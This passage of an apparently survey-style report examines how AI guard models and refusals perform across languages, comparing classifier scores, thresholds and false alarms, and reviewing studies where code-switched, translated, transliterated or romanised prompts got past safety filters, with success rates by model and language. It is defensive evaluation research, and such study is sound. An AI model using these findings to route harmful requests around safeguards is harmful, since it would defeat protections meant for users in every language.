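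Outside researchers can study the models that are least safe in English, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models. With enough computing power, they could measure the refusal direction in one of these models and test whether it is weaker in English, or whether English requests get more complete answers once the model decides to help.

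## Input and output classifiers outside English

When the main model answers a harmful request in Arabic, a guard model may still block the exchange, but the chance of that depends heavily on the guard. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some guards did almost as well in Arabic as in English, while WildGuard, which was trained on English, let most harmful Arabic prompts through.

### From text to verdict

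In most recent guard models, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. The guard, itself a language model, then gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe how to turn two of these scores into a decision. If z_safe and z_unsafe are the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" as the first token of the model's reply, then

p_unsafe = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

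and the system blocks the text when p_unsafe reaches the threshold. Only the difference between the logits matters. Suppose it is 2.0 for an English request, so p_unsafe is 0.88 and a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. If the same request in Burmese gives a difference of −0.4, p_unsafe is 0.40 and the request goes through.

Other guards vary this design. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, writes one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. Operators choose whether to treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). YuFeng-XGuard, from another Alibaba team, starts its reply with a code for "safe" or for one of 28 kinds of harm, and operators can set a separate threshold for each kind.

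Language can affect a guard's result at every step. A tokenizer may break words in a rare script into many small fragments, as Oppong and colleagues saw with Amharic. The pretrained base model determines how much of the text the guard can process, and the fine-tuning examples train it on what to flag. WildGuard was fine-tuned on English examples, and on translations of the same prompts it scores 83.1 in Spanish and 52.8 in Arabic. The base model and tokenizer probably account for most of that difference, since the guard had no safety examples in either language.

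Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, checks for 14 harm categories, and text outside them can pass in any language. Developers also often set a single classification threshold for all languages.

### Scores in English and Arabic

Two test sets supply most of the published scores by language. PolyGuardPrompts, from Kumar and colleagues, is the WildGuardMix test set in 17 languages, with about 29,000 items in all. Every language has the same items, so differences in score come from the language or the translation. RTP-LX covers toxic language more than dangerous requests. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) describes it as around 1,000 prompts, some professionally translated from English and others written by hand to draw out culture-specific toxic text.

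The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100. The PolyGuardPrompts prompt scores come from *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025). The last column averages scores across eight other languages for PolyGuardPrompts and 30 for RTP-LX.

| Test | Guard model | English | Spanish | Japanese | Arabic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
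| PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | WildGuard | 88.8 | 83.1 | 72.2 | 52.8 | 70.5 |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 74.4 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 58.2 | 60.8 |
| | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 89.8 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, responses | WildGuard | 74.5 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
| | Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 55.3 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 78.4 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| RTP-LX, prompts | WildGuard | 93.9 | 80.3 | 53.1 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
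| | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 74.8 | 77.4 | 53.9 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

WildGuard scores 36 points lower in Arabic than in English on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, and 77 points lower on RTP-LX. Qwen3Guard in strict mode scores about four points lower on each. PolyGuard, which was trained on translations of WildGuard's training data, scores 85.4 on the Arabic prompts in PolyGuardPrompts. Developers can evidently avoid a gap as large as WildGuard's in a language they train for.

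All these figures come from companies that make guard models, and each company's own product ranks at or near the top of its tables. Their scores for other companies' products are more informative, and these mostly agree. For Llama Guard 4 on Arabic responses, the two Alibaba teams report 46.8 and 46.7. They differ more on WildGuard's average for RTP-LX prompts, with 43.9 in one report and 50.8 in the other. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), a report from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, gives 55.2. The reports may average across languages differently, but WildGuard does badly in all three.

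### Missed harm and false alarms

An average F1 does not show how many harmful prompts a guard misses. Bai and colleagues also report precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. On PolyGuardPrompts, Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 0.957 but a recall of 0.581, so it misses 419 of every 1,000 harmful prompts. On RTP-LX, its precision is 0.955 but its recall is only 0.294, so it misses 706 of every 1,000. A guard can keep its precision high by flagging few prompts, and Bai and colleagues point out that several guards do this outside English.

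Llama Guard 3 scores only 50.0 on RTP-LX in English. At similar precision, that means it misses about two-thirds of the harmful English prompts too, so language is not the main reason for those 706 misses. Its harm categories probably leave out much of the offensive language in that test. WildGuard's problem on RTP-LX, however, is language. Its F1 of 93.9 in English means it misses at most about 115 of 1,000 harmful prompts, but in Arabic it misses roughly 900 if its precision is near its average for all languages.

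The same report makes it possible to estimate false alarms. If p is the share of harmful items in a test, R is recall and P is precision, then

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − R) − pR(1/P − 1)

The second term is the share of all items that are harmful and missed, and the third is the share that are harmless and flagged. Llama Guard 3's accuracy of 0.808 on PolyGuardPrompts gives p ≈ 0.43. About 2% of the harmless prompts must therefore have set off the guard. On RTP-LX, p comes to about 0.75. The same calculation for five guard settings gives these errors, with false alarms rounded to the nearest ten:

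| Guard model | PolyGuardPrompts: missed per 1,000 harmful | PolyGuardPrompts: flagged per 1,000 harmless | RTP-LX: missed per 1,000 harmful | RTP-LX: flagged per 1,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 419 | 20 | 706 | 40 |
| WildGuard | 360 | 20 | 615 | 30 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 249 | 30 | 646 | 30 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 129 | 90 | 168 | 290 |
| Granite Guardian | 206 | 150 | 68 | 610 |

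IBM's Granite Guardian has the second-highest F1 on the RTP-LX prompts, 0.875, even though it flags about 61% of the harmless ones. Three-quarters of these prompts are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.86. Qwen3Guard's strict mode flags 29% of the harmless prompts, which makes its similar scores across languages on RTP-LX less reassuring. Its results on PolyGuardPrompts, where flagging everything would score only 0.60, are better evidence that it works in many languages.

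Harmful messages make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of either test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and Llama Guard 3 performs as it did on PolyGuardPrompts. It would catch 58 of the 100 harmful messages and flag about 200 harmless ones, so its precision would be 23%, compared with 96% on the test. Recall does not depend on how common harmful messages are, so it is a better guide to what a deployed guard will miss, if the harmful messages resemble those in the test.

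### One threshold for every language

A single threshold can cause missed harm in one language and false alarms in another. Suppose that in English the logit difference is 2 for every harmful prompt and −3 for every harmless one. A threshold at 0, a probability of 0.5, separates them. In a second language all the differences are 2.5 lower, so harmful prompts score −0.5 and the guard misses every one. In a third they are 3.5 higher, so harmless prompts score 0.5 and the guard blocks them all. Harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones in all three languages, so a separate threshold for each would correct every mistake. If both kinds of prompt score −1 in a fourth language, no threshold can separate them, and the developer needs a better model or more data.

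Switching Qwen3Guard's 8B model from strict to loose mode lowers its RTP-LX score by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison and found drops of 10 and 46 points. Presumably the model had labelled many more toxic prompts "controversial" in Arabic than in English. An operator who chose the loose mode to reduce false alarms, and tested the change only in English, would badly underestimate its effect on Arabic speakers. On the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, the same switch lowers the score by only three points in English and four in Arabic, so the size of the drop depends on the kind of harm.

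*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found both misses and false alarms among guards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). Nemotron Nano 9B's recall fell by 3.8 percentage points in high-resource languages, 4.3 in a medium-resource one and 5.5 in low-resource ones. Two smaller guards, with four billion parameters each, instead tended to block more in Swahili and Amharic. Across five small guards, recall fell by an average of 0.9 points in low-resource languages and false alarms rose by an average of 0.9 points, but these averages hide larger shifts in individual models.

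Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, one of the two smaller guards, changed about 11% of its verdicts in each of these languages, though some would probably have changed for reasons unrelated to language. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B showed no change at any resource level. Newer and larger models may therefore have much less of this problem, at least in the study's five non-English languages. Amharic is the only one of the five with a non-Latin script, so the study cannot separate the effect of script from that of scarce data.

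Training data can make a guard too likely to flag harmless text in a particular language. Astroware AI's *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns about datasets in which non-English languages appear mainly as a way to disguise attacks. If most of the Swahili examples in a training set are harmful, a guard can learn to treat Swahili itself as a sign of harm. HaloGuard's developers therefore included both safe and unsafe examples in each of its 46 languages.

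Setting a separate threshold for each language requires labelled examples in that language. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of general classification models, chose a threshold on 1,000 US English items to meet a 95% reliability target, then applied it to 51 other combinations of language and region. The guarantee did not carry over, even though the models' confidence remained fairly accurate on average. The study concludes that a system needs its own calibration sample in every language it serves. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If recall measured on 100 harmful examples is 80%, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

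More cautious thresholds may also make speakers of some languages wait longer if a system sends uncertain cases to human reviewers, as *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) points out. That study found that translating the inputs narrows the language gaps. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), whose tests include safety classifiers, warns that systems with thresholds checked only in English make less reliable decisions in lower-resource languages and give no sign of it.

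### Prompts and responses

Classifying a prompt means judging what the user wants, and classifying a response means judging whether the answer does harm. Someone may ask a hostile question and get a harmless reply. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that datasets disagree more about prompts than about responses, and suggests that some datasets label borderline prompts safe on the assumption that the main model will answer safely, while others label them unsafe so that the guard stops them at the start. A classifier's low score on prompts can therefore reflect a different policy as well as poor understanding of the language.

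The RTP-LX results fit this explanation. Llama Guard 3's recall on RTP-LX is 0.294 for prompts and 0.643 for responses, while on PolyGuardPrompts it is about the same for both, at 0.581 and 0.575. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, an older general-purpose model that Bai and colleagues used as a guard, caught 45% of the harmful RTP-LX prompts and 93% of the harmful responses.

However, checking the response does not remove the language gap. On PolyGuardPrompts, WildGuard's score falls from English to Arabic by 36 points on prompts and 30 on responses. Llama Guard 4's score falls by 16 points on prompts and 20 on responses. A system that uses the same guard for both checks has two chances to catch a harmful exchange in Arabic, but the guard performs worse in Arabic than in English on both.

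High scores on RTP-LX responses prove very little, because about 95% of the responses are harmful. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.973, the same as the best result in Bai and colleagues' table, which came from Granite Guardian flagging nearly everything. Bai and colleagues' F1 of 0.50 for WildGuard on PolyGuardPrompts responses also warrants caution, since the two Alibaba reports give 0.64 and 0.66. Bai and colleagues ran every guard through one common output format, which may not suit WildGuard.

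### Languages with few or no scores

The PolyGuardPrompts tables give separate results for nine languages (English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish), none of which is low-resource. *BabelSafe* adds Dutch, German, Portuguese and Turkish, which also have plenty of digital text. Doing nearly as well in Korean as in English is a useful result for a guard, but it is weak evidence of how the guard will do in Twi or Burmese, because the base model and the tokenizer have had much less text to learn from in those languages.

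RTP-LX covers more languages, but the published tables combine 30 of them into one average. Qwen3Guard in strict mode averages 83.9 across this group. One language could score 30 while the other 29 averaged 85.8, and the table would not show it.

Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give separate results for smaller languages in *IndicGuard*. They trained a four-billion-parameter guard on English and ten major South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Its F1 on prompts was 0.89 in English and averaged 0.88 in the other ten. They then tested it on six languages left out of its safety training. Scores ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali, with Assamese, Dogri, Maithili and Sanskrit in between. The guard did worse on culturally specific harms, with an F1 of 0.70 for Konkani responses in that category.

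These results show that safety training can carry over to related languages, with a noticeable loss, but not how well the guard would handle Hausa, which is unrelated to any of the languages in its training set. Bramhecha and colleagues also used Google Translate to produce their data in the ten languages, so the gap there is small partly because the test data resembles the training data.

The paper's claim that the guard never flags harmless prompts has almost no support. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 0.00% on XSTest, an English test that pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with truly harmful ones. But its two accuracy figures, 58.57% and 58.67%, match 263 correct out of 449 and 264 out of 450, as if 449 prompts had been treated as harmful and only one as harmless. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the team probably mislabelled most of them.

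*UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of guard models it tested scored highest in English. The best English scores were 98.6 for a Qwen model and 97.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, but the paper calls English scores a "deceptive ceiling" because they do not carry over to low-resource languages. Llama Guard 3 and other guards with fixed policies scored only modestly even in English.

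### What developers say about language coverage

Official support for a language seems to make only a modest difference to how well Llama Guard performs in it. Krasnodębska and colleagues list eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. On the prompts of PolyGuardPrompts, Llama Guard 3 scores 76.8 in English. It averages 70.1 in Spanish, French and Italian, which are supported, and 66.3 in Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese, which are not.

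The Qwen team says that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. "Supports" here means that the guard accepts text in a language. Its published multilingual tests cover about 40 languages for prompts and 17 for responses, so well over half of the 119 have no published score. Most of the tested languages are reported only as part of an average.

Outsiders have fewer ways to check closed systems. Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow and what to block. The *HaloGuard 1.0* report notes that Anthropic has not released the classifiers' weights, so researchers cannot run PolyGuardPrompts through the classifiers alone. To show how well such a classifier works in Hausa, the company would have to publish its recall and false-alarm rate for that language at the threshold it uses.

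## Mixed-language and romanised prompts

A guard model can score well in both Hindi and English without having been trained on any labelled messages that mix the two. Most published scores come from test sets that present each language separately, in its standard script. Seventeen languages make 136 possible pairs, and people may write either language in a pair in more than one script.

Mixed-language text is common, but safety labels for it are rare. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a collection of 376,000 manually annotated examples of mixed Hindi and English, notes that such text varies between Latin letters and Devanagari, the standard script for Hindi. Its annotations cover tasks such as language identification and translation, not safety. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, found labelled code-switched datasets for only a few language pairs, all including English. *Does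 the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) generated its own questions and answers in mixed Hindi and English because it could not obtain naturally occurring ones.

### Different ways to write the same request

"Mujhe ek easy recipe chahiye" ("I need an easy recipe") is an example of code-switching. Two of its words are English, but Hindi supplies the grammar, which makes Hindi what linguists call the matrix language.

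Romanised text can be in a single language. "Kal barish hogi" is Hindi for "it will rain tomorrow", written in Latin letters instead of Devanagari. Spelling varies from writer to writer, and romanisation can lose information. For example, Chinese written in Latin letters without tone marks uses "mai" for both "buy" and "sell". A tokenizer also splits romanised words into different pieces than the same words in their usual script, so a model may handle one form much better than the other.

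Transliteration means writing words in the letters of another script, as when the French "merci" becomes "мерси" in Cyrillic. Romanisation is transliteration into the Latin alphabet. Translationese is text that reads like a translation, such as "I press you the thumbs" for a German phrase that means "good luck".

### Results by kind of change

*Minionese* compares four versions of the same requests: ordinary machine translation, code-switching with English, transliteration and translationese. It starts from 385 harmful English prompts, each paired with a harmless one of similar structure and length. It covers 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by how much training data exists for them. The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, three open models with about eight billion parameters each.

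With ordinary translation, success rates were higher in languages with fewer resources. Llama's average was about 8% in the highest-resource tier, which includes Spanish and Chinese, and over 70% in the two lowest. Translationese had higher success rates than ordinary translation in several middle-tier languages. In Korean, for instance, it raised Aya's rate from 14% to 51%.

The success rate of code-switched prompts varied less from tier to tier. They succeeded against Llama 82% of the time in Yoruba and 85% in Zulu, and against Aya 62% of the time in both. Full translation was sometimes more effective than mixing languages, since Llama refused none of the fully translated Yoruba prompts and only 3% of the Zulu ones.

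Transliteration gave the most extreme results. Romanised Korean and Hindi prompts each succeeded 99% of the time against Llama, and romanised Chinese prompts 97%. But transliterated French, Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic prompts had a 0% success rate against both Aya and Qwen. According to the paper, the effect of transliteration depends more on a language's script than on its resource level.

The Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic results weaken that conclusion. Both languages already use Latin letters, so romanising them should change little except accents. Yet Qwen's rate fell from 75% to zero in Yoruba and from 90% to zero in Scottish Gaelic. Something other than a change of script must have affected the text or the scoring. The zeros also conflict with the paper's statement that Aya was 95% compliant in the poorest tier, because two of the five languages in that tier had no successes under one of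 the four changes.

An answer counts as a "success" if WildGuard does not label its English translation as a refusal. The team discarded answers that were very short or in an unexpected language, but a fluent answer to the wrong question would still count. The high rates in Yoruba and Guaraní therefore show that the models rarely refused, but are much weaker evidence of how often they gave useful help.

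### Harm missed, or noticed without a refusal

*Minionese* also offers an explanation for the missing refusals. A model may not represent the request as harmful, or it may represent the harm too weakly along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

In an invented example, a model refuses when its activity along the refusal direction passes 5. In English, harmful prompts score 8 and harmless ones 1. In Turkish they score 4 and 1, so the model still separates them but refuses neither. In Guaraní both score 1. Strengthening the signal on prompts that look harmful could fix the Turkish case. It would not help in Guaraní, where the model first needs to understand the prompt better.

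The team looked for the two failures by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The score was at least 0.85 in the three richer tiers, even for languages in which the models often answered harmful prompts. In Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the later layers.

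The team also measured the angle between the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English and the corresponding direction in each other language. The angle was about 40 to 65 degrees in the richest tier and 85 to 90 degrees in the poorest. Two directions at 90 degrees do not overlap, so the result for the poorest tier fits the small overlap that Oppong and colleagues found in African languages.

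The explanation is also consistent with Aziz and colleagues' finding that harmful prompts in low-resource languages often score too low to cause a refusal. But in most cases the team found both failures together, a weakened harm signal and a weak refusal signal. The team's analysis is also only correlational, unlike the intervention by Aziz and colleagues.

The paper proposes that code-switching disrupts how a model identifies a prompt's language, but this explanation for mixed text is still a hypothesis. The paper's main internal measurements come from fully translated prompts, and it leaves a direct test to future work.

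### The 46.7% result

In the best-known claim about code-switching, Yoo and colleagues reported that mixed-language prompts produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English prompts. They used GPT-4o to blend the English and translated versions of the 315 MultiJail requests, and tested ten models in May and June 2024.

The headline figure of 46.7% does not match the results in the paper. For the six models with full scores, the average attack success rate more than doubled, from 14.2% in English to 30.4% with mixed prompts. Among those scores, 46.7% appears only as the success rate of mixed prompts against Qwen 1.5 (7B), so the headline may be a slip. The increase is clear for five of the six models. The rate for GPT-4o rose from 13.7% to 26.0%, even though it gave relevant answers to only 67% of mixed prompts, compared with 89% of English ones.

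Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception. Mixed prompts succeeded against it 3.2% of the time, less often than prompts entirely in Chinese, Korean or Javanese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had probably trained it on the underlying requests, since many MultiJail prompts come from the company's published safety data. If so, the low rate reflects the model's familiarity with those requests, but it also suggests that what a model learned about a request in English can carry over to a mixed-language version.

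The prompts contained 7.8 languages on average, and hardly anyone writes that way. In a follow-up on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, success increased with the number of languages, and prompts mixing two languages already succeeded more often than prompts in one. The two-language result is more relevant to bilingual users, but it comes from only two models, both now out of date.

### Changing which part is in another language

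Most studies compare a mixed prompt with an English one, so they cannot show whether any effect comes from the mixing or just from the presence of another language. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, designed a narrower comparison by dividing each request into what the user wants the model to produce and the subject of that request. A harmless equivalent would be "Escribe una receta for lentil soup" and "Write a recipe para sopa de lentejas". Both ask for the same thing in a mix of English and Spanish, but the first has the instruction in Spanish and the second has the subject in Spanish.

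The team used 190 harmful requests, with Spanish and Chinese as the other languages. The table gives each model's refusal rate in English, followed by the difference in percentage points between the two mixed versions. A positive number means the model refused more often when the harmful subject stayed in English.

| Model | Refused in English | Spanish difference | Chinese difference |
|---|---|---|---|
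| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 | +2.6 |

Twelve independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive when no real effect exists. Of the eight differences in the table, only Mistral's for Spanish remained significant after a correction for this. Gemini's two differences and DeepSeek's for Spanish may be real, but the study is too small to confirm them.

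Mixing languages still had an effect. Translating the harmful subject from English lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 8.3 points for Chinese and 6.7 for Spanish, and DeepSeek's by 6.3 for Spanish. These effects remained significant after correction. Gemini's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.2% to 9.6% when only the harmful subject was in Spanish, and to 10.1% when the whole prompt was, so translating the rest added little.

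The harmful subject was also usually longer than the rest of the request, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese compared with 5.3, so the experiment cannot separate the role of a phrase from the amount of foreign text. Automatic checks on the prompts removed every request about copyright and most of those about chemical or biological harm. The scoring is fairly trustworthy, since in 182 of 185 sampled responses the main judge and human annotators agreed on whether the model had refused.

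Spoken prompts show a similar pattern of modest averages and large differences between models. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine audio models on harmful spoken requests in five European languages. The average success rate was 16.4% for requests in one language, 17.0% for English mixed with another language and 20.9% for two languages other than English. One model, SALMoNN, instead fell from 24.8% to 10.7%. Refusals were 11.8 points lower on average for requests mixing two non-English languages than for those in one language, but harmful answers made up only 4.5 of those points, and evasive or irrelevant replies made up the rest.

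### Why romanised prompts can look safer

In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found that romanised prompts were much less successful than prompts in native script. When each model had to return a formal decision to comply, refuse or abstain, the success rate was 0.755 in native script, 0.416 in romanised text and 0.488 in text that alternated between scripts line by line. The alternating text was in a single language, so the last figure does not measure code-switching.

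These rates measure how often models complied with harmless tasks, not how often they gave harmful answers. The prompts wrapped tasks based on Wikipedia text in the kind of instructions that jailbreaks use, and the benchmark counts compliance as a successful attack. A model that abstains because it cannot read romanised Odia looks safer on this score. So does a model that returns its decision in the wrong format, because the scoring treats a malformed reply as an abstention. The drop may therefore reflect poor comprehension or needless refusals more than protection against harm.

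The response format matters even more than the script. When the models could answer freely, success on the wrapped tasks was at least 0.93 for every model. On a separate set of 60 unwrapped harmful requests, the models failed to refuse only 12% to 21% of the time.

The effect of romanisation also varied greatly by model. Gemma 2 9B's rate fell by 64 points and GPT-4o's by 9, while the rate for Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, hardly changed. The average fall by language ranged from 23 points in Tamil to 43 in Urdu. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri link the falls to how tokenizers fragment romanised text, but the correlations are weak, at around 0.3.

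### Classifiers on prompts people wrote

Nearly all these studies use mixed-language text generated by software. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, instead collected prompts from students and other participants at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India. The participants looked for ways that image generators produce offensive or harmful pictures, and could write in any language. The team then ran the code-mixed prompts and their English translations through ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, and Perspective API, which scores toxicity.

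| Verdict on the two versions | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Both passed | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| English flagged, mixed passed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Mixed flagged, English passed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Both flagged | 3.33% | 15.66% |

For 2.13% of the prompts, ShieldGemma flagged the English version but passed the mixed-language version. These made up 39% of the prompts it flagged in English, a figure that on its own suggests code-switching defeats the filter quite often.

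But many verdicts changed the other way, from passed to flagged. ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the English versions and 4.90% of the mixed ones, and Perspective API's two rates differed by only 0.3 points. Mixing changed which prompts the classifiers flagged far more than it changed how many they flagged. One classifier, for example, wrongly flagged a request for a picture of a man holding "igiya" but passed the same request with the English word, "rope". Some changes from flagged to passed may, in turn, have corrected false alarms in English. Without a human verdict on each prompt, the comparison cannot show how many of the 2.13% were dangerous misses.

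### One request in three written forms

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) does have a label for every prompt. Its test set contains 2,049 prompts, each written in Bangla script, in romanised Bangla, and in Bangla mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that each system classified as safe. The average covers six general-purpose models that the team used as classifiers, three of which also appear separately.

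| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| Average of six general models | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |

Code-mixing raised the three guard models' miss rates by only two or three points. Romanisation roughly doubled the miss rates of PolyGuard and IndicGuard, the two that did best in Bangla script. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer romanised prompts than native-script ones, though it still missed over half. Miss rates alone cannot show whether Llama Guard 3 recognised more harm in romanised text or just flagged romanised text more often, whether or not it was harmful.

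The models' own answers changed less consistently. Without a guard, the six general models complied with 35.8% of harmful requests in Bangla script, 36.6% in mixed text and 34.0% in romanised text. GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 44.2% in Bangla script to 53.0% in romanised text, while Command A+'s fell from 32.0% to 17.8%. But Command A+ also responded appropriately to only 25.2% of romanised prompts that were offensive but deserved an answer, down from 71.0% in Bangla script, so its lower harmful compliance was probably a side effect of being less helpful with romanised prompts. With IndicGuard as an input filter, the models complied with an average of 16.5% of harmful requests in Bangla script and 22.6% in romanised text, so the guard helped less with romanised text, which it recognized less well.

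The team's own classifier missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any form. That number makes the classifier look better than it is. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are product complaints fitted into templates, and none of the unsafe prompts come from that source, so a classifier can do well by learning to recognise customer complaints.

Training the classifier on one form at a time gives a more useful result. The table shows the F1 score averaged over four severity levels, multiplied by 100.

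| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanised | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanised | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

Training on Bangla script carried over fairly well to mixed text but poorly to romanised text. Software generated both the mixed and romanised versions, and nobody checked them by hand. Software spells more consistently than people do, so a classifier could do even worse on real romanised messages.

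### How far the claims generalize

The most broadly supported claim is that a safeguard's result on one written form does not reliably predict its result on another. Changing only the form of a request can change the verdict, as happened with main models, guard models and a toxicity scorer. The direction of the change is much harder to predict.

Mixed-language prompts usually get around safeguards more often than English ones, but the increase is close to zero for GPT-5.4-mini and large for several older or smaller models. Compared with writing the whole request in the other language, mixing may add very little, as with the guards tested on Bangla, or even make the model more likely to refuse, as with Llama in Yoruba. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of work on mixed-language models, therefore overstates the evidence when it describes code-switching as a consistently potent way around safety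 filters.

Claims about romanisation need to include the model, the script and a definition of success, because the same label can cover a non-refusal, compliance with a harmless task or a harmful answer. No study here measures how often safeguards miss harmful chat messages that bilingual people wrote themselves.

*Code Mixologist* recommends adding code-mixed examples to safety training. For Bangla, romanised examples look more urgent, because a classifier trained only on native script handled much of the mixed text but failed on most of the romanised text.

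## Benchmarks and automated judges outside English

Tests before release are meant to find weaknesses like the one in romanised Bangla, but they can share the blind spot of the other safeguards. If a guard model and the LLM judge that scores the test both fail to recognise a threat in Yoruba, the system gets a good score and nobody learns of the failure.

A judge's mistakes can hide a gap between languages completely. Let r be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

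m = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests in English and 30% in Swahili. An automated judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers in both languages, but it catches 90% of the harmful ones in English and only 60% in Swahili. The measured rates are 22.0% in English and 21.5% in Swahili, so the model looks slightly safer in Swahili. If people label a sample of answers in each language, evaluators can estimate the share of harmful answers the judge catches (s) and the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags (f). They can then estimate the true rate (r) from the measured rate (m) using r = (m − f)/(s − f). Labels for English alone would not show that the judge misses a larger share of harmful answers in Swahili.

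### Where errors enter a multilingual test

A typical test starts with a few hundred harmful requests in English. Translators or software put them into other languages, the model answers, an LLM judge labels each answer, and the evaluators report the share labeled unsafe. Each step can add an error.

The English requests limit what the test can find. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark with seven categories of local harm, such as regional separatism. None of the seven appears in the widely used lists of harms from MLCommons and Llama Guard. The paper also cites FLAMES, a benchmark built around Chinese values, which got unsafe answers from ChatGPT 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese benchmarks. FLAMES also uses more adversarial prompts, so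 its local content explains only part of the difference.

Translation can remove or change the harmful content in a benchmark. ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text for SafetyBench, a benchmark in Chinese and English, and altered some of the unsafe answers it did translate. In LinguaSafe, 71% of the Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones initially had errors. A language model and then people revised them, which reduced the error rates to 12% and 3%.

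An accurately translated prompt can still be a bad test in another country. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the joint government exercise in ten languages that the Frontier Model Forum's brief mentions. Canada's evaluators judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about violating copyright involved the work of T. S. Eliot, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a helpful answer broke no law there.

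The judge can then mislabel the answer. In that exercise, judges and people disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a given address. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

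Finally, a single score can hide large differences between languages. On RabakBench, a benchmark from Singapore, the guard model WildGuard has an F1 of 78.9% in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.3% in Tamil. The average is about 41%, far from both scores. Small choices in how evaluators calculate a score can also change how models rank, as happened in Migone's rankings.

### What 37 benchmarks cover

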